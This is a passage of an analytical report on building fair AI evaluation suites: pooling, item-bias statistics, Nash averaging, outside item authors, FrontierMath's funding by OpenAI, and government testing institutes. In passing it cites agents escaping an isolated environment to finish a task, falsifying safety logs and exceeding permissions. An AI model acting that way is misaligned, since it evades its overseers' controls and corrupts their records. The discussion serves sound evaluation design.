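Later studies disagree about how well old pools work for new kinds of system. Yilmaz and Mitra (2020), in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, simulated pools built only from traditional search systems and found that they could be unfair to systems based on neural networks. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, tested a real collection, TREC-8, by having assessors judge 3,842 more documents found by new systems and by old submissions left out of the original pool. Only 158 were relevant, and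 the rankings before and after adding the new judgments had a correlation above 0.99.

The original TREC-8 pool was deep and included searches guided by people, which found many relevant documents that automatic systems missed. Items from outside experts could play a similar part in an AI suite. Voorhees and colleagues warn that checks based on the existing contributors can reveal real problems but can't prove there are none.

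Organisers can reduce the risk by expanding the pool when a new system arrives. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) left out each of six families of search systems in turn. Treating their unique documents as irrelevant reversed the order of ten pairs of systems on one dataset, eight on another, one on a third and none on a fourth. Judging the new documents whenever a system joined removed all 19 reversals. The equivalent for an AI suite would be to invite items from each new developer, but that developer could then submit selectively.

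### Testing items one at a time

Exam designers can test each item for differential item functioning because each group may contain thousands of pupils, but a suite with four systems yields only four results per item.

Results from four systems are too few to identify a favoured item. Suppose all four are equally good, and each passes 60% of items independently. System A will be the only one to pass $0.6 \times 0.4^3$, or 3.8%, of neutral items. In a suite of 400 neutral items, about 15 will therefore appear to favour A.

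Running each system many times would show which results are reliable, but the organiser would still have to match the systems on ability, which it can estimate only from the same suite. In the earlier suite of 100 items that only A passes and 100 neutral ones, A scores 80% and B 30%. The two do equally well on the neutral items, but A's total score makes it appear much more able. Matching systems on total score would therefore make the neutral items appear to favour B. Exam designers often remove suspicious items, re-estimate ability and test again, but in this suite they could remove the neutral items instead of the ones that favour A.

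Estimates of ability also depend on the statistical model. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, points out that item response theory can assign different abilities to two AI models with the same accuracy if the items they miss differ in discrimination.

Researchers have begun to apply these tests to language models, using far more models than a certifier would have. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* used results from 1,823 to 5,000 models per benchmark and studied five families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. It split the models' owners into two halves and looked for biased items separately in each. Between 32% and 39% of the fifth of items that looked most biased in one half were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20% by chance. The two halves agreed on which family benefited most for 44% to 73% of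 these shared items.

So the biases were partly real, but the list of suspicious items was unreliable even with that much data. Replacing the full benchmarks with the least suspicious items reversed the order of only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families, although it reversed many more of the near-ties. No family gained on every benchmark, as one would expect if nobody had chosen the items to help a particular developer.

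Removing every item that fails such a test could also remove much of a suite. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compared models' results in English and in translation. On average, 48% of items in a set of mathematics problems and 32% in a broad test of knowledge behaved significantly differently from the English versions. These percentages may not carry over to comparisons between developers. Even so, an organiser would be wiser to use the tests to decide which items an expert should examine first.

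### Nash averaging

An organiser can change the weights of items instead of removing them. This makes most sense when contributors submit many versions of the same item. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which three systems average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. Adding a minor variant of the third task changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the ranking.

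Their solution, *Nash averaging*, treats the table of scores as a game. One player chooses a mix of systems to make the average score as high as possible, while the other chooses a mix of tasks to make it as low as possible:

$$\max_p \min_q \; p^\top S q$$

Here *S* is the table of scores, *p* the weights on the systems and *q* the weights on the tasks. In equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own weights. The organiser uses the equilibrium task weights to average each system's scores. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads the weights most evenly.

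Suppose A scores 80% on coding and 60% on office work, while B does the reverse. The table shows what happens when A's developer adds a third topic.

| Topics in the suite | Ordinary average | Nash average |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and office work | A 70%, B 70% | A 70%, B 70% |
| The same, plus an exact copy of coding | A 73%, B 67% | A 70%, B 70% |
| The same two, plus database repair, on which A scores 55% and B 40% | A 65%, B 60% | A 55%, B 40% |

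In the second row, the two copies of coding share the weight that coding had before, so the copy doesn't help A. In the third row, A's developer adds database repair, a different topic that also suits A. Nash averaging puts all the weight on it because it is the hardest topic for the better system, and A's lead grows from 5 points to 15. The method neutralises copies, but it can magnify the effect of a distinct item that favours one system.

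It also works badly on individual pass-or-fail items. If every system fails one item, that item gets all the weight and they all tie at zero. With two systems, A and B, removing the items both fail doesn't solve the problem. They still tie if each passes at least one item that the other fails, even if A passes hundreds more than B. The organiser would have to group items into topics first, and the choice of groups would influence the result.

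Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published results for 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari games. The human tied with the best AI agents, which suggested to the team that the collection had too many games that suited the agents of the time. They acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the tasks and takes control away from the user. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that it may judge systems on only a few tasks and gives organisers no way to make important tasks count for more. A safety certifier could hardly use the method, because it might give no weight to tasks about biological weapons.

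### Later methods of reweighting

Copied tasks are easy to disguise with small changes, and Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) point out in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* that invariance to exact copies guarantees nothing in that case. In their method, the organiser chooses a measure of distance between tasks, and tasks that are close together share some of their weight, so adding a near-copy has little effect on the weights of distant tasks. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) extends protection against exact copies to a wider class of games.

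A contributor can get around distance-based weights by choosing items that look different but share a bias. Suppose A handles a certain file format better than its rivals. A could submit one item requiring a legal summary and another requiring a chemistry table, both in that format. If the organiser measures distance by subject, the two items are far apart and both keep most of their weight. Measuring distance by which systems pass would group these items together, but it could also group fair items that share only the fact that A is good at them.

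Yuan and colleagues reweighted contributors instead of items. They gave more weight to a model's test the more closely its results agreed with the weighted average of all the tests, then recalculated the average and the weights until the weights settled. Models whose tests received low weights tended to show more self-bias, and the inverse of the weights had a correlation of 0.86 with the self-bias measured on human-written tests. Together with other corrections, such as having the models reword one another's questions and check one another's answers, the reweighting raised the correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833.

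Unlike rival developers, the seven models in that experiment were not competing. In a suite with four developers, three might submit items that every leading system passes, while the fourth submits harder ones. The fourth developer's results would then differ most from the average, so the organiser would give its items the least weight even though they are the most useful.

### When the system really is better at its developer's items

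A developer could object that its model does better on the items it contributed because the model is really specialised. If the developer sells mainly to hospitals, for instance, removing its medical items would penalise it for being good at something useful.

Evidence from schools supports this kind of objection. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) trained language models to predict differential item functioning from the text of 42,180 English and mathematics items. Many of the words that predicted it came from small topics that the test designers had deliberately included, so those items were working as intended.

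The most useful evidence is the system's score on items that outsiders write about the same topic. Suppose system A leads its rivals by 20 points on its developer's medical items, by 14 on medical items from independent doctors, and not at all on other subjects. Specialisation in medicine then explains about 14 of the 20 points. The other six could come from how the developer selected the items, from training on them or from familiar wording, but with 100 items in each group they could easily be chance. If A had no lead on the doctors' items, the developer's claim that A specialises in medicine would be much less convincing.

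An organiser can also rewrite the developer's items. A model with real medical skill should still do well when the wording, file format or patient details change, while an advantage from selection or memorised answers should shrink. Yuan and colleagues used a language model to rewrite items this way. An organiser could use human experts, at least for the items that decide a close result.

Neither check can show whether a suite has the right share of medical items. A may deserve its lead on those items and still gain too much from it if they make up half of a general-purpose suite. If the organiser set topic quotas in advance, it can keep A's medical items but give the topic only its planned weight.

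## Suites written without the developers

Statistical checks often miss small biases, and they miss items that are easy for every system. An organiser could avoid both problems by refusing items from any developer whose system it tests.

### The case for outside authors

An author with no system in the test gains nothing by choosing items that a particular system passes. The organiser therefore doesn't have to estimate how many items the author discarded, or guess why.

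Outside authors help most when a suite has a pass mark, because they don't share the developers' interest in easy items unless the people paying them do. Developers also can't train on items they have never seen, and a small company faces the same unfamiliar test as the large ones. AILuminate's commissioned prompts and the expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam show that organisers can build large suites this way.

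The case for writing suites without the developers is weaker if outsiders don't know enough to write good items, can't afford to write hard ones, or depend on the developers anyway.

### Whether outsiders know enough

Outsiders find serious problems in AI models. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It counted 211 findings about identifiable models or developers that might amount to a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Nobody outside the companies can say how many failures these evaluators missed.

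Esposito and Zhang argue that few people can write items hard enough for the best models. Writing them takes deep knowledge of a subject, judgement that nobody can reduce to rules, familiarity with how AI systems fail, and skill in designing tests. A chemist might write a question that stumps most chemists but that every leading model answers easily.

Experts also make mistakes. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed the following month, together 42% of the original 350.

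Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models scored higher after the corrections but ranked similarly. Errors by neutral authors may therefore do little harm to a ranking, but they matter more under a pass mark. If the mark is 88% and 15% of the answer keys are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 85% and fails.

A mathematician can write a hard problem without knowing anything about AI, but someone writing a safety item has to guess where agents go wrong. The developers know more about that, as the GitHub incident showed.

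### Why hard items may become more expensive

Esposito and Zhang's main argument about cost is that a useful item has to be about as difficult as the best models can manage. If $b_j$ is the item's difficulty and $c$ the ability of the leading models, they make its usefulness

$$\phi(b_j-c)(1-z_j)$$

The function $\phi$ is highest when difficulty equals ability. The term $z_j$, between zero and one, measures how far developers have already seen the item or optimised for it. As models improve, $c$ rises and old items lose their value, even if nobody has leaked them.

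They don't specify $\phi$, but a natural choice from item response theory is proportional to $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is a model's chance of passing the item. By that measure, an item that a leading model passes 95% of the time is about a fifth as informative as one it passes half the time.

Esposito and Zhang then assume that the cost of writing a test item rises at an increasing rate with its difficulty, because fewer and fewer people can write harder items. If so, a benchmark costs more to maintain as models improve. This conclusion depends on the assumption, which they support with pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work.

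The data cover more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. Those with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials earned 35% to 50% more, while those doing routine tasks earned almost no premium. But micro1 sells expert labour, so it benefits if people believe expert labour is scarce and valuable. The figures also compare pay for easy and hard tasks, but they don't show that pay for hard tasks rises as models improve.

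A safety suite would be affordable even at the highest premium. Suppose an item takes 20 hours to write and check, and an expert who normally earns $100 an hour charges $150. A suite of 400 items would then cost $1.2 million in labour instead of $800,000, which is still small next to the $100 million certificate imagined earlier.

Replacing items may be the greater expense. *Calabi-Yau at 50*, an account by one of FrontierMath's problem writers (2026), recalls that models solved about 2% of the problems at first. By the summer of 2026, the best solved 90% or more. Corrected answer keys explain some of the rise, but in under two years the benchmark still lost most of its power to distinguish between leading models. If a 400-item suite lost 30% of its useful items every quarter, the organiser would need 120 new ones each time, which would cost $360,000 on the same assumptions.

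Esposito and Zhang expect private organisations to spend too little on writing new test items, because they receive only part of the benefit. Suppose new items cost $1 million and are worth $3 million in total to the people who rely on the scores, but the organisation that writes them can collect only $600,000. It won't write them, although they are worth more than they cost. This is an argument for public funding or a compulsory levy, neither of which requires developers to write the items.

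### When items don't have to get harder

The cost argument is strongest for rankings. A certificate may instead require agents to meet a fixed standard, such as never using a stolen password. The organiser still has to vary the test so that agents don't recognise it, but doesn't have to make it harder whenever models improve.

The suite may need many items. If an agent breaks the rule 1% of the time, an organiser needs about 300 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. These trials can take little work if a program generates the simulated networks.

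Mathematics also has a supply of hard problems that nobody needs to be paid to invent. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) lists more than a dozen collections of unsolved problems. Epoch AI has built one suite from open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. It lets a model try each problem once, for up to 72 hours and at a cost of up to $300. People or AI systems have since solved 17 of the problems.

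Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes another suite, for which working mathematicians propose unsolved problems and an editorial board judges how interesting they are. Because the problems are unsolved, developers have no answer key to leak or memorise. The board accepts only problems whose solutions a computer can check.

Suites written without the developers can't rank systems if every system fails every problem. Safety organisers also have no comparable stock of problems, and a computer often can't tell whether an agent's reply was deceptive.

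### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Outside authors may still depend on a developer for money. FrontierMath is the best-documented case.

Epoch AI approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to provide money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

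Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December. Epoch then acknowledged the funding, but did not explain who owned the problems or could see them until January 2025, after contributors and researchers had raised concerns.

Many of the mathematicians hadn't known that an AI company was paying for their work. Most believed that only Epoch would use it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch's contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, and it later admitted that it should have done so systematically. OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal.

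Epoch AI withheld some FrontierMath material so that it could check OpenAI's results. By March 2026, OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest, it could see 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions. Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* give the results for two OpenAI models.

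| Model | Tier | Solved when OpenAI had the solutions | Solved when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch saw "no evidence of over-fitting" in the first result, and neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant. But this is a weak test because Tiers 1–3 have only 53 withheld solutions. Chance could produce a gap of about 15 percentage points, so a real advantage of 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

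The withheld Tier 4 problems may also have been easier. Suppose a rival's model had solved 5% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the withheld ones. GPT-5.4 Pro's own-item advantage would then be (25 − 55) − (5 − 55), or 20 points, even though it did worse on the problems OpenAI could see than on the withheld ones. Epoch could check this by publishing the same breakdown for other companies' models.

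OpenAI's funding didn't keep its models in first place. When Epoch released the corrected benchmark in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. As with GDPval, a rival's lead doesn't prove that the sponsor had no advantage.

The concern with FrontierMath is that one developer could study most of the test while its rivals couldn't. An organiser can prevent that by refusing to give a sponsor ownership of the items, access to them or control over disclosure. FrontierMath isn't a case of selective submission, because mathematicians wrote the problems and there is no sign that OpenAI chose them by how models scored.

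### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter on how AI companies should host outside evaluators. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent. No leading AI company owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and their pay doesn't depend on what they find.
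- Each company admits several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them disclose their disagreements.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with only temporary and limited redactions.
- Companies don't retaliate over unflattering results, and the evaluators' funding is secure even if they report some.
- Evaluators get the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees.

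The letter concerns people who assess a company from inside, but most of its conditions would also suit people who write a shared suite. FrontierMath's original contract would not have met the third condition, because Epoch couldn't name its sponsor without permission. The ban on other significant business could be harder to meet, since the firms with the most experience of writing AI tests often sell their services to AI developers.

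The fifth condition addresses outsiders' biggest weakness. An evaluator who can read a company's incident reports and question its staff can learn about failures that the company would never have turned into test items.

### What government institutes do

Government institutes mostly write their own tests, commission them or use published ones. There seems to be no public record of an institute accepting test items directly from a developer for a suite used to score that developer's model.

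The UK's AI Security Institute designs and runs its own evaluations. In the United States, CAISI has used its own private suite, PortBench, and 285 difficult hacking challenges from a university's training platform. It used outside benchmarks in the same evaluation, including SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming tasks that OpenAI published. An institute can therefore rely on a developer's choice of test items without asking the developer for any.

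CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The data company Scale AI published its first benchmark with the center in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject, chemistry that could serve good or harmful purposes, and that Scale produced 600 questions with experts' help. The partnership began in February 2025 and took 20 months to publish its first suite. Scale also builds tests for private companies, which could create a conflict of interest if its customers include the developers it helps to evaluate.

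The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, began another testing programme in the summer of 2026. It runs models on hidden data, at first in quantum science, genomics and video analysis. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers and other experts can supply datasets, which model developers can't see. But NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* opens participation to anyone who accepts the rules and doesn't prohibit a company from supplying both a dataset and a model. That dataset wouldn't be hidden from the company. The programme's participation agreement may be stricter.

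In July 2026, NAAIMES, a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published advice for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* (2026) tells them to define what they want to measure, read the test items where possible, and check whether models have already mastered a benchmark or trained on it, but it has no rule about items written by a developer under test. It covers using existing evaluations, not writing new ones, and it leaves out tests of agents and of how models tend to behave, the areas where developers' private knowledge of failures matters most.

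Public ownership doesn't guarantee independence, because a government may want a favoured company to pass or a foreign one to fail. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) said that the centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

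Secrecy makes such influence hard to detect. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August without releasing the document or its metrics. Outsiders therefore can't check who supplies the tests.

### Developers pay for items they can't see

Developers could pay for a suite without writing it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)*, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would collect fees from AI companies and assign accredited auditors to them, so companies couldn't choose their own. An organiser could pay item writers from a similar fund and keep the items hidden from everyone who contributed money.

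The fees in that proposal are voluntary, so a developer could threaten to stop paying after a bad result. Multi-year commitments would reduce this threat, and a compulsory levy would remove most of it.

Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping live items secret while publishing the procedures, such as who governs the benchmark, how it selects authors and when it retires items. Readers could then look for conflicts of interest without developers getting anything to train on. The organiser would also have to stop developers from recording the items when it runs them on the companies' own servers, or the items would be secret only until the first test.

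This design removes the developers' influence over individual items, but it doesn't get them to share what they know. Outsiders would write tests for the failures they could find or imagine. If every company had privately seen its agents falsify safety logs and no outsider had thought to test for it, even a well-funded, independent suite could miss the problem.

### Developers report failures and outsiders write the items

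A developer could instead describe a kind of failure and let outsiders write the test items. After the GitHub incident, for example, OpenAI could report that an agent had broken out of its isolated environment to complete a routine task. Outsiders could then write 20 items with different tasks, networks and weaknesses, and OpenAI wouldn't know the details.

The design reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it, because the developer could still choose which failures to report. It would prefer those that it had fixed and its rivals hadn't. Suppose such failures make up a fifth of the suite, and system A leads system B by 30 points on them and they tie on the rest. A would lead by six points overall. If A's developer had instead filled that fifth with items that only A passes, A would lead by 20 points.

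Reporting failures promptly would reduce it further, because a developer that must report a failure before fixing it exposes its own weakness. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is supposed to write rules for reporting safety incidents, and those reports could also go to the item writers. The rules would need to cover failures in internal tests, since a company may catch the most informative failures before they harm anybody.

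Reports can also be too vague to use. An author can learn much less from "Agents sometimes exceed their permissions" than from a record of the commands the agent ran. The organiser could ask for that record, with customers' data and dangerous details removed. Even then, the organiser can't easily tell whether a developer that reports nothing is hiding its failures or found none.

### Outside authors inside the companies

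The access that the AI Evaluator Forum wants would let outsiders look for failures themselves. An author could read a company's internal test results, choose the failures that matter and write new items about them, so the company would no longer decide which failures the suite covers.

But a company that admits such authors could score lower than one that refuses. Suppose outsiders working at A's developer write 100 items about A's weaknesses, of which A passes 40% and B passes 60%. The organiser adds 100 neutral items, on which each system scores 60%. A scores 50% overall and B scores 60%, although the two systems are equally good. The same bias affected OpenAI's tests of Claude, which used conversations designed to defeat OpenAI's own models, but here it would affect a published ranking.

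The organiser could require access to every company in the test and take the same number of items from each. Equal numbers wouldn't ensure equal difficulty, because one company may keep better records or have more candid staff. Publishing a separate score for the items drawn from each company would show readers some of the imbalance. But each company would also see how much its openness had lowered its overall score, and might be less forthcoming in the next round.
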